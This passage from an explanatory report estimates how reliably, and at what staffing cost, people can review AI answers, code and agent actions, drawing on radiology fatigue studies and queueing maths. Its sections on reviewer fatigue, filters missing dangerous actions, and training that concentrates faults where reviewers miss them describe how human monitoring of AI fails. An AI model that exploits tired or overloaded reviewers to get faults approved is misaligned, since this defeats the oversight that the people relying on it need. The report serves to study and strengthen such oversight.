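$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

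where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 actions. Each further review then lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th review and stays there.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, of which 83 were dangerous by Turan's own labels. These are the results for a capacity of 25:

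| | Guard sends 64% to the reviewer | Guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 80 | 125 |
| Share of dangerous actions that get through | 42% | 57% |
| Dangerous actions that get through (of 83) | about 35 | about 47 |

When the guard sends everything, the reviewer works at 20% reliability for roughly the last 60 actions. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer would miss about 52% of them. The simulated figure is slightly higher, at 57%, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late. When the guard sends only the 80 actions with the highest scores, some dangerous ones run without review, but the reviewer checks far fewer actions while exhausted. In total, about 12 fewer dangerous actions get through.

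The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Turan did not fit the curve to real people and says testing it would require a human study. The simulated reviewer never takes a break or recovers, which may make a long queue look worse than it is. The label "dangerous" is also open to dispute. When Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe and another only 45.

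Turan's simulated reviewer also starts out catching every dangerous action, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh. The relative declines are similar, though. The testers' catch rate fell by about 70% by the time they had seen 50 or more prompts, and the simulated reviewer's falls by 80% over 40 reviews once past capacity. If the whole simulated curve were scaled down to start at 17%, the reviewer would catch about 10% of dangerous actions when sent 64% of all actions, compared with about 7% when sent everything. Choosing the right number of actions to send therefore can't make up for a reviewer who misses most of the dangerous ones from the start.

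Hospital research gives some idea of what a real curve might look like. Clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety warnings in the studies reviewed in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006). Researchers often blame "alert fatigue", which could mean that clinicians have too much to handle at once or that they have stopped responding to a familiar message.

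In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But clinicians with more patients and visits were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

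These acceptance rates have the same weakness as approval rates, since the clinicians may have been right to ignore many of the repeated reminders. Still, the clinicians responded less when reminders came in clusters or told them nothing new, which casts doubt on a curve like Turan's, in which reliability depends only on how many items the reviewer has already seen. A coding agent that asks ten times in a few minutes to run nearly the same harmless command may therefore wear down a user's attention more than one that makes ten varied requests over a day.

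## Which medical findings carry over to the review of AI?

The best measurements of reviewers come from people who read medical scans and slides. Radiologists miss more under certain conditions, and people who review AI output work under the same conditions. They should therefore miss more too, but only if whatever causes radiologists' misses is also present in AI review and nothing about AI output changes the faults to be found. Even then, the medical findings support only the direction of the effect, not its size. A change that makes radiologists catch a tenth fewer faults could make AI reviewers catch half as many, or barely affect them.

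The table shows how far the conditions match. Its entries describe typical cases.

| | Medical images | AI answers and drafts | AI-written code | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one item | 35 seconds to 40 minutes | A few minutes | Up to an hour or more for a large change | Seconds |
| Prevalence of faults | Under 1% in breast screening, much higher in hospitals | Often high | Unknown, probably high | Probably low |
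| Self-pacing | Usually, but with a queue waiting | Yes for clinicians, often not for hired graders | Usually | Yes, but the user's own task waits |
| Reviewer training | Years of specialist practice | Anything from a short briefing to a medical degree | Programming experience | Often none |
| Feedback on misses | Real, but can take years | Rare | Quick if a test or a user exposes the fault | Quick if the damage is visible |
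| Agreement on what counts as a fault | Readers differ, but a biopsy can settle it | Often no agreed standard | Tests settle part of it | Depends on what the user wanted |
| Interruption of other work | Seldom, because reading is the job | Yes for clinicians, no for graders | Often | Nearly always |
| Can a mistake be undone? | A later scan may catch it, but the delay remains | Until someone acts on it | Usually | Usually, but not a sent email or a leaked file |

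Medical screening and AI review may differ most in prevalence, or how often there is something to find. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) report in *Screening Mammography* that about seven women in 1,000 have cancer at screening. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a study in which raters judged that AI-drafted chest X-ray reports had missed something in 18.5% of evaluations. The rate for the radiologists' own reports was nearly as high, at 17.8%.

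Medical judgments of what counts as a fault are less exact than they seem. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, and their sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97%. The researchers could tell which readings were right because each woman either had cancer or didn't, but there is no test like a biopsy to settle whether a chatbot's advice is faulty.

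### Haste, rarity, long shifts and self-pacing

If the finding about rushed reading carries over, reviewers with less time will let more faulty AI output through. The direct evidence mostly supports this. People working under time pressure followed more faulty AI advice on logic puzzles when the advice came first, and pathologists under a countdown moved their estimates slightly further towards an AI's. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, because reviewers are unlikely to report a fault they never look at, whatever they are reviewing. Its size is much less certain. A radiologist in a hurry still has to write a report, but someone checking an AI draft can finish at once by accepting it, so the same cut in time could do more harm.

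Many reviewers of AI code are probably short of time already. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code the agents write (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

The low-prevalence effect is the finding most likely to carry over, because researchers have seen it in luggage searches and tasks with coloured dots as well as in mammogram reading. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also found it among people who label images for AI systems. When targets were rarer, the labelers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one.

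In that condition, the group's pooled judgment missed more than its average member did. This is expected with a majority vote, because if seven people each independently miss 55% of faults, the majority will miss about 61%.

The rarity of faults should matter most in reviewing agent actions and least in reviewing AI drafts, where faults are common. But people miss common faults too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. A filter that passes only suspicious items to people should therefore help, but to a limited extent. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expect that using AI to remove the easy normal scans would raise radiologists' sensitivity, because disease would be more common among the remaining scans. They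 also expect it to tire radiologists, because those scans would be harder.

Medical findings on long shifts suggest that AI reviewers should make more errors late in a long day, and especially at night, but nobody has properly tested this. The drop in catch rate among Anthropic's testers happened within a session and may reflect habituation, while the "brain fry" survey counted errors that workers remembered. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, but those ratings don't measure missed faults. Lost sleep probably harms AI reviewers as it harms radiologists, because it reduces general capacity. How much an ordinary nine-hour day affects their performance is unknown.

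The finding that experts who set their own pace keep their sensitivity throughout a session is the least safe to apply to AI review. If it carried over, skilled reviewers could check AI output for an hour or two with little loss of accuracy. But the medical evidence is divided. English mammography readers showed no significant fall in sensitivity over 200 cases, while Backmann and colleagues found a clear fall in Norway. People who answer permission prompts also set their own pace, and their catch rate still seems to fall. They are rarely expert reviewers, so this doesn't refute the finding, but it does mean that self-pacing alone is not enough to prevent a decline. No study has followed expert reviewers of AI output through long sessions with known faults in the queue.

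### Faults that adapt to the reviewer

Training can make a model's faults harder for reviewers to catch, whereas tumours don't become harder to see because radiologists keep missing similar ones. When developers train a model on people's approval, only the faults that reviewers catch lower its reward. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the remaining faults will therefore be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They write about AI agents that do safety research, where a fault could lead a company to release a dangerous model, but the reasoning applies to anything people rate.

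Suppose a model produces 100 obvious faults and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious faults and 30% of the subtle ones. Their overall sensitivity is 60%. Training then removes each kind of fault in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle faults | 100 | 70 |
| Faults caught | 120 | 30 |
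| Faults that get through | 80 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 37.5% |

The reviewers' sensitivity has dropped by more than a third, even though they are as good as before. Fewer faults get through, so the output has improved. A fall in sensitivity after the model is trained therefore doesn't by itself show that people are worse off. They would be worse off if training also taught the model new ways to hide faults, or if a company still assumed its reviewers caught 60% of faults.

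In a pilot for the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, students checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers imitated this with an automatic rater that rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A program that failed only on harder cases therefore earned full reward. After the model was trained this way, students approved more faulty programs.

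The strength of this effect in commercial models is uncertain. Chandna and colleagues, who found the errors in that study's training code, doubt that its results are good evidence about normal training. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on their users' reactions. Developers can make training depend less on human approval by rewarding results that a program can verify. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, credit such training for much of the recent progress of AI agents. Under such training, faults may be concentrated in whatever the automatic checks don't cover.

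Fatigue could make the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop, which they haven't measured, in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers treat those approvals as success, and the next model produces more confident summaries that are easier to skim. In medicine, the disease itself can't adapt to a tired radiologist's judgments in this way.

### One fault in many items

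Cancers in two patients usually arise separately, but a model can repeat one mistake in thousands of items. When Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering training, each of their models chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. An earlier version of the model that the original researchers had released chose B in 88.5% of cases, and those researchers hadn't known. A reviewer who judges one answer at a time has no reason to find an argument for B odd, so the pattern appears only when someone looks at many answers together.

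Repetition of the same fault makes the outcome of review more extreme. Suppose 100 items contain the same fault and reviewers catch 30% of such faults on average. If each catch is independent, a reviewer will find about 30 of them and almost certainly at least one. But if 30% of reviewers always recognise this kind of fault and the others never do, a lone reviewer has a 70% chance of passing all 100. Average sensitivity is the same in both cases, so an organisation can't use it to tell which risk it faces.

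Repetition also means that a reviewer who recognises a fault in AI output can have it corrected everywhere, whereas a radiologist who finds one cancer helps only one patient. This wider correction depends on someone having the job of tracing the fault back to the model.

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both reviewers miss the same errors. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, two people's ratings of the same program correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with whether the program worked (0.49). Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem with evidence. Ten AI-written papers may each support the conclusion that a model is safe, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, they provide little more evidence than one.

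### Reading as a job and approving as an interruption

The ten expert readers in the study by Soh and colleagues had a median of 19 years' experience and read a median of 6,000 breast examinations a year. Few people who approve an agent's commands have comparable experience. Experience with one model may also become outdated when the next model arrives, and some AI mistakes are unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to check for it.

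Lack of practice doesn't always mean more misses. Among the 28 radiologists who read the same mammograms, the seven who didn't routinely read them caught about the same share of cancers as the others (84% and 85%). They raised more false alarms (specificity was 56%, compared with 66%). A false alarm in a test has little consequence for an unpractised radiologist, but a developer who refuses a harmless command delays their own work, which probably makes unpractised users more likely to approve commands.

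Even within AI review, care in one task doesn't seem to carry over to another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). This may be because they rely on agents more, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

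These percentages come from volunteers describing their own habits, so they may not hold for developers in general. The comparison is still a reason for caution about applying any of the medical findings to the review of AI. If someone can review code carefully and approve commands carelessly on the same afternoon, we can't infer much from studies of radiologists about how closely that person reads an approval prompt. The likely reason, which Mitchell and colleagues point to, is that users of an agent have to supervise it while pursuing their own goal.

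### The laboratory effect

Radiologists don't behave in a test exactly as they do with patients. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) gave this difference its name. In that study, nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had earlier judged in the clinic. The test set also included other mammograms and contained far more cancers than usual. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another.

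Other studies suggest the opposite, that readers miss more in the clinic than in the test. Soh and colleagues found reasonable agreement between the two, with sensitivity apparently higher in the test. They note that in two earlier studies where readers did better in the clinic, the readers had extra help there, such as additional images or computer-aided detection. Their own design has a different problem. They tried to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed. They managed this for five of the ten readers, which fixed those readers' clinical sensitivity at about 50%, and had to use fewer missed cancers for the rest. A reader who usually catches more than half would improve on a second reading even if the test changed nothing. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by slipping known cases into a hospital's ordinary work,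 and they also found more misses in the clinic. Because studies have found differences in both directions, there is no standard correction for laboratory figures.

Nearly every AI study that has measured how many faults people catch tested them under conditions that differ from ordinary work. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, and the volunteers who judged agent requests probably saw far more unsafe ones than daily users do. Wen and colleagues paid people $3 for a correct judgment of an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, a more direct reward for accuracy than most jobs offer. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, the AI that misled radiologists was simulated.

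Records of real use, such as approval rates for permission prompts or logs of how clinicians handle drafted replies, don't have this weakness, but they seldom show which items were faulty. Few AI studies combine realistic conditions with known faults, whereas breast screening has large studies that do.

### Is radiology too hopeful a guide, or too gloomy?

Findings from radiology may understate how hard it is to review AI output. Radiologists are specialists, and the diseases they look for don't adapt to them. They also usually form their own view of an image, while a person checking an AI draft starts from an answer that already sounds finished. Later illness reveals some of the cases radiologists miss, while bad AI answers often go unnoticed.

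The comparison with medicine may also make the problem look worse than it is. Many AI faults are far more common than cancers at screening, so reviewers have less reason to expect every item to be sound. Programs can check much of an agent's code, and Reid and colleagues note that software errors surface quickly. They regard software as an exception, though, and give law as a field where a qualified person has to judge the work. Most mistakes by agents can be undone, unlike a year's delay in treating a cancer. When Cursor's automatic check blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer route without a person having to decide.

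A pessimistic reading of the radiology findings probably overstates the limits of human review for code with thorough tests, because people don't have to find every fault by looking. The findings are more likely to understate those limits for permission prompts and for advice that no program can check. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Such a change may be impossible to reverse and may come up once in hundreds of routine prompts, in the middle of other work, a combination of conditions that radiologists seldom face.

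## How many reviewers would oversight take?

An organisation that wants people to check what its AI systems produce can estimate the staff it needs from four numbers:

$$\text{reviewers at work} = \frac{\text{items per day} \times \text{share reviewed} \times \text{time per item}}{\text{net review hours per person per day}}$$

The share reviewed is 100% if people see everything, or the escalation rate if an automatic filter chooses what they see. Time per item is an average over easy and hard items. If reviewers glance at everything but look closely at only some items, the formula from cervical screening gives that average. Net review hours exclude breaks, meetings and other duties, and assuming six net hours in an eight-hour day is fairly optimistic.

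The result is the number of people needed at work on one day, so the total staff must be larger. A year has 8,760 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks, after holidays and sick leave, covers 1,760 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. If reviewing must also continue during breaks and meetings, each person covers only 1,320 hours, and the post takes six or seven people.

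An estimate based only on the number of items can suggest that fewer reviewers are needed when the work has actually grown. Bruls and Kwee (2020), in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, converted each on-call X-ray, ultrasound and CT at a Dutch hospital into units that reflect its time and complexity. In January 2007 the hospital did 2,980 of these examinations, worth 15,172 units. In January 2020 it did 2,740, worth 24,584 units, because there were fewer X-rays and far more CTs. The count fell by 8% while the work grew by 62%, and the hospital added no on-call radiology staff. Bruls and Kwee report that the workload quadrupled, but they start from January 2006, when both figures were less than half their January 2007 levels. The records for January 2006 may be incomplete.

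### 200,000 agent actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each. That would take 1,667 hours a day and require about 278 reviewers, each working six net hours and judging 720 actions. Thirty seconds is plausible, since Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on an action and the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took about 39 seconds when they had the agent's full log.

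If a filter escalates 2% of the actions, or 4,000, and reviewers spend three minutes on each one, the work takes 200 hours and requires about 33 reviewers.

The smaller team might also catch more dangerous actions. Suppose 20 of the 200,000 actions are dangerous and the filter flags 89% of them, as Anthropic's classifier did in the experiment with paid testers. About 18 dangerous actions then reach the reviewers, or one in every 225 they see. Each reviewer sees one about every two days, compared with one every 14 days for someone checking unfiltered actions. If the reviewers catch half of what reaches them, they stop about nine of the 20 and spend 22 hours per catch. Reviewers who check every action for 30 seconds and catch 14%, like Anthropic's testers, stop about three and spend nearly 600 hours per catch.

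This comparison depends heavily on the filter. If the filter recognised only 30% of the dangerous actions, 14 of the 20 would run without review, however good the reviewers were. The 89% figure comes from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, and the comparison also assumes that a filter could do as well while escalating only 2% of all actions.

Many companies avoid hiring reviewers by leaving approval to the people who use the agents, but this doesn't reduce the total review time. If 2,000 developers each approve 100 actions a day at 30 seconds per action, each developer spends 50 minutes a day on review, which adds up to the same 1,667 hours. No one budgets for those 50 minutes, so developers probably spend far less.

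### One answer a week for 1.2 billion people

Chatbots are a much larger case. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company, most of whom presumably use ChatGPT. Suppose reviewers read one answer per user per week, spending 30 seconds on each. That would take 10 million hours a week. At 30 net hours per reviewer per week, 333,000 reviewers would have to be at work, and OpenAI would need to employ about 394,000 to allow for leave.

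Both assumptions are low. Many users get more than one answer a week, and 30 seconds is enough to notice an insult but hardly enough to check a claim about a drug dose. At three minutes per answer, the shortest time Bard's graders were given, reviewing the same answers would take 60 million hours a week and two million reviewers.

Reviewing a random sample would take far fewer people. Reading one in 1,000 of those answers for 30 seconds each would take 10,000 hours a week, or 333 reviewers, which a large company could afford. Reviewers could use the sample to measure how often a model goes wrong and to find kinds of faults that developers could then fix for everyone. But sampling can't be relied on to stop bad answers from reaching users, because each one would have a 99.9% chance of going unread.

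### How large must an audit be?

The size of a useful sample depends on how rare the faults are and how well reviewers spot them. If p is the share of items that are faulty and S is the reviewers' sensitivity, a randomly chosen item leads to a catch with probability pS. The chance of at least one catch in n items is

$$1 - (1 - pS)^n$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives, when faults are rare,

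$$n \approx \frac{3}{pS}$$

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. For a third example, take a fault rate of one in 10,000 and reviewers who catch half of the faults they see. The audit needs 60,000 items. At five minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or 28 reviewers for six weeks. On average, the sample contains six faults and the reviewers find three.

| Fault rate | Sensitivity | Items needed | Hours at five minutes each |
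|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 600 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 6,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 33,000 | 2,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 214,000 | 18,000 |

The same formula can be used to calculate the fault rate that a clean audit rules out. If reviewers who catch half of all faulty items check 60,000 items and find no faults, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than one item in 10,000 is faulty. If they catch only 14%, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than one in 2,800 is faulty. An organisation therefore can't calculate this limit without knowing what share of faulty items its reviewers catch.

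Catching a fault once shows that it exists but gives only a rough idea of how common it is. To estimate the rate to within about 20% either way, reviewers need to catch it around 100 times, which in the third illustration means reviewing two million items, or 167,000 hours of work.

The formula also assumes that each catch is independent of the others, which fails when a model repeats one kind of fault that only some reviewers recognise. If half of reviewers recognise it, one reviewer checking all 60,000 items has only a 50% chance of finding any. Splitting the items among five reviewers raises the chance to 88%, and splitting them among 20 raises it to 94%. An audit for rare faults should therefore use many people for a short time, even though a small permanent team would be easier to manage.

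Drawing the sample from suspicious items greatly reduces the work. In the first illustration, one escalated action in 225 was dangerous, so reviewing about 1,350 escalated actions would give a 95% chance of catching at least one dangerous action and would take 112 hours. But that audit would not cover the dangerous actions the filter let through, which nobody would otherwise see.

### Which inputs matter most

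The staffing formula only multiplies and divides, so doubling any of the first three inputs doubles the staff. The inputs differ in how far each could plausibly be from the planner's guess. The table starts from the filtered case, which needs 33 reviewers, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Lower staffing | Higher staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net review hours | 6 | 7 hours: 29 reviewers | 4 hours: 50 reviewers |
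| Time per escalated action | 3 min | 1 min: 11 reviewers | 10 min: 111 reviewers |
| Escalation rate | 2% | 0.4%: 7 reviewers | 4%: 67 reviewers |
| Actions per day | 200,000 | 100,000: 17 reviewers | 1,000,000: 167 reviewers |

The two escalation rates, 0.4% and 4%, are modelled on how often Anthropic's and Cursor's classifiers block actions in everyday use, although a blocked action often goes back to the agent instead of to a person. Because the rates differ tenfold, a small change to a filter's settings can affect the number of reviewers needed more than any change to the working day.

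Volume is the hardest input to plan for because it can grow fast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that software engineers at Anthropic increased their code commits fivefold in six months. If agent actions at the company in the illustration grew at the same rate, it would need 167 reviewers instead of 33. To manage with the original 33, it would have to cut the escalation rate from 2% to 0.4%. The lower rate is safe only if the filter has improved enough to justify it, but a manager with a backlog will be tempted to cut the rate anyway.

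Cutting the time per item from three minutes to one removes 22 of the 33 posts, apparently the easiest saving, but the formula doesn't include how many faults reviewers catch. The experiments on rushed readers suggest that their sensitivity would fall too, by an amount nobody has measured for agent actions.

### Why a fully busy team falls behind

With six hours each, the 33 reviewers can judge 3,960 actions a day, which is 40 fewer than they receive, so the backlog keeps growing. Even a team with exactly enough hours would struggle, because requests arrive unevenly. A reviewer who is idle for ten minutes in the morning can't use that time when 15 requests arrive together in the afternoon.

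Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple result for one reviewer when requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others. The average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is

$$W = t \times \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho}$$

where t is the average time per item and ρ is the reviewer's utilisation, the share of available time that the arriving work fills. With three-minute items the waits are:

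| Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 min |
| 80% | 12 min |
| 90% | 27 min |
| 95% | 57 min |
| 99% | almost 5 hours |

Raising utilisation from 50% to 80% adds nine minutes to the wait, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds four hours and gets only 4% more work out of each shift. If every item took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long but would climb in the same way.

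Actions wait much less time when reviewers share one queue. If the 4,000 escalated actions arrive evenly around the clock, they keep 8.3 reviewers busy on average. With ten reviewers on duty and one queue, utilisation is 83% and an action waits a little under a minute. If the same ten people each had a separate queue, the average wait would be 15 minutes. But staffing ten posts day and night, with cover for breaks, takes about 66 employees, twice the 33 from the basic formula.

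When reviewers specialise, they can't all work from one queue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language. A moderator who reads only Finnish can't help when the Italian queue is long, so small language teams need more slack than large ones to keep the same waiting times. Calculating time budgets from the published head counts would also require the number of items people reviewed and the hours they spent on them. Review of AI output is divided in the same way, since a lawyer can't clear a backlog of code changes.

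Sorting requests by urgency also helps, if someone can tell which are urgent. Suppose a reviewer is busy 90% of the time and one request in ten is urgent. If the urgent requests go first, they wait about three minutes instead of 27, while the others wait about 30. Current agents make this difficult. An Anthropic engineer quoted in Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) compared them to children who ask for help as urgently with a juice box as with a bleeding finger.

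The queue may not grow as the formula predicts, because reviewers can speed up. The cervical screeners in Indianapolis did so by calling doubtful cells normal. A manager who watches only the waiting time would then think the team was coping well. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures that multi-agent systems can produce. From the outside, this failure may look like short queues and quick approvals.

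### How many agents can one person supervise?

Many people who oversee agents don't work through a queue of strangers' requests. They start several agents themselves and go back and forth between them. Robotics researchers have long studied the same arrangement with people who control several robots, and call the number of machines one person can keep going the fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

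Neglect time is how long a machine can work usefully by itself, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If an agent works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can in principle run six agents.

That figure assumes that the agents politely take turns. When they ask at random moments, some have to wait while the person deals with another. The standard queueing model for one person and a fixed number of machines gives these averages for the same ten and two minutes:

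| Agents | Share of the person's time taken up | Wait per request | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 min | 2.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 min | 4.0 |
| 12 | almost 100% | 12 min | 5.0 |

Going from six agents to 12 adds only about one agent's worth of work and leaves the person with no free time. The real limit is probably lower than in the model, because someone who returns to an agent after half an hour has to remember what it was doing, which lengthens the interaction. With three agents, the person in the model still has about half their time free. Workers in the "brain fry" survey felt less productive when they used more than three AI tools, though an AI tool is not the same as an agent.

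Poor supervision can also raise the fan-out, because the formula includes the time spent on each request but not whether that time was enough. Someone who approves each request after 20 seconds instead of two minutes raises the fan-out from six to 31.

### 70 assistants for 3,000 robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already run this kind of operation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, or for fewer cars if some were parked. By the rule of five people per post, Waymo would employ about 350 assistants.

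Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. Waymo doesn't say how much of that time the assistants spend waiting for a request. If they are busy half the time, which would keep response times short, the average ride uses less than a minute of human help.

The ratio is possible because the assistants respond only when a car's software sends a question about something it can't resolve. The software can then use or reject their advice. Watching every car one-to-one would take 3,000 people at a time and about 15,000 on the payroll. The weakness of this arrangement is that a car sends no question if its software misreads the road without registering uncertainty. Approval prompts for coding agents differ because the user is supposed to catch even actions that the agent wouldn't flag as uncertain.

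Waymo published these numbers two weeks after Senator Ed Markey wrote to it and six other companies. He asked each company 14 questions about its remote operations, according to a report from his office. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency". In its report, Markey's office argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter standards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver.

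The ratio of assistants to cars may not last. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty and more than 2,300 employees. It could manage with far fewer if the cars request help less often, but nobody outside the company could easily tell whether they were doing so because they needed less help.

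### What Anthropic's staff would have to read

Anthropic's report on its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The company had not hired a separate team of reviewers. Even if employees did nothing but supervise, they could spend at most ten minutes on each hour of agent work.

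Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department. The last column shows each result divided by 30 net hours.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Full-time readers needed per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 0.4 |
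| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 0.9 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 1.4 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 14 |

An engineer who set aside ten hours a week for reading could get through 2.4% of the output. Much of what a coding agent writes is intermediate work that never reaches a finished product, so this figure exaggerates the need for review. However, it also assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is realistic only for ordinary prose. Careful code review covers about 50 words a minute, at 400 lines an hour and perhaps eight words a line.

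Employees have responded by managing the agents instead of reading everything. "Meta-work", which includes writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, reports that this rise took six months. The share is 29% in infrastructure teams. These are shares of sessions, not of working hours. In some of the sessions, employees hand the checking to another agent, for example to sort incoming requests or to review a first agent's output.

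Agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck. Neely points out that this figure includes time when the person has gone home for the night, which could account for much of it. A person who works 40 hours is away for 76% of the week, so an agent that finished its task just as its owner left each evening would be idle most of the time, even if the owner answered instantly during the day. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether idle agents matter. For oversight, a waiting agent does no harm, and pressure to keep agents busy pushes reviewers to approve faster.

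Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, human interventions per session in its own use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If sessions per person grew by more than about 64% over the same period, each person still intervened more times in total.

### Cost and the supply of qualified people

Reviewing routine actions costs far more in total than reviewing dangerous ones. If a reviewer costs $40 per paid hour, including overheads, and reviews for six hours of an eight-hour day, a 30-second look costs 44 cents. Looking at all 200,000 daily actions in the first illustration would then cost $32 million a year, compared with $3.9 million for the filtered version. Reading one answer a week for each of OpenAI's users would cost about $28 billion a year.

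If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and reviewers stop 14% of the dangerous ones, reviewing everything costs about $32,000 in wages for each dangerous action stopped. That is worth the money only if the average dangerous action would do more damage than that. With the filter, and reviewers who stop half of the dangerous actions they see, the cost falls to about $1,200. So a company that finds full review too expensive may still be able to afford human review with the filter.

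Those figures assume that suitable people are available at $40 an hour. Waymo can recruit widely, because its assistants need a driving licence, a clean record and good colour vision, and it trains them for the rest. It runs centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A smaller team, based only in the United States, handles harder cases, and only its members may move a stopped car. AI companies could divide their review in the same way, with a large general team and a few specialists. But specialists' time is already scarce. If the 60,000-item audit needs doctors or security engineers at $150 an hour, its cost rises from about $270,000 to $1 million, and 28 of them have to leave their other work for six weeks.

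Published staffing estimates for AI oversight are rare, so outsiders can seldom check whether a company has enough reviewers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how well people and systems oversee agents' actions. It also says that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from within the company. A useful report would need to include the inputs to the staffing formula as well as a head count, since 300 reviewers could be ample for one company and far too few for another.

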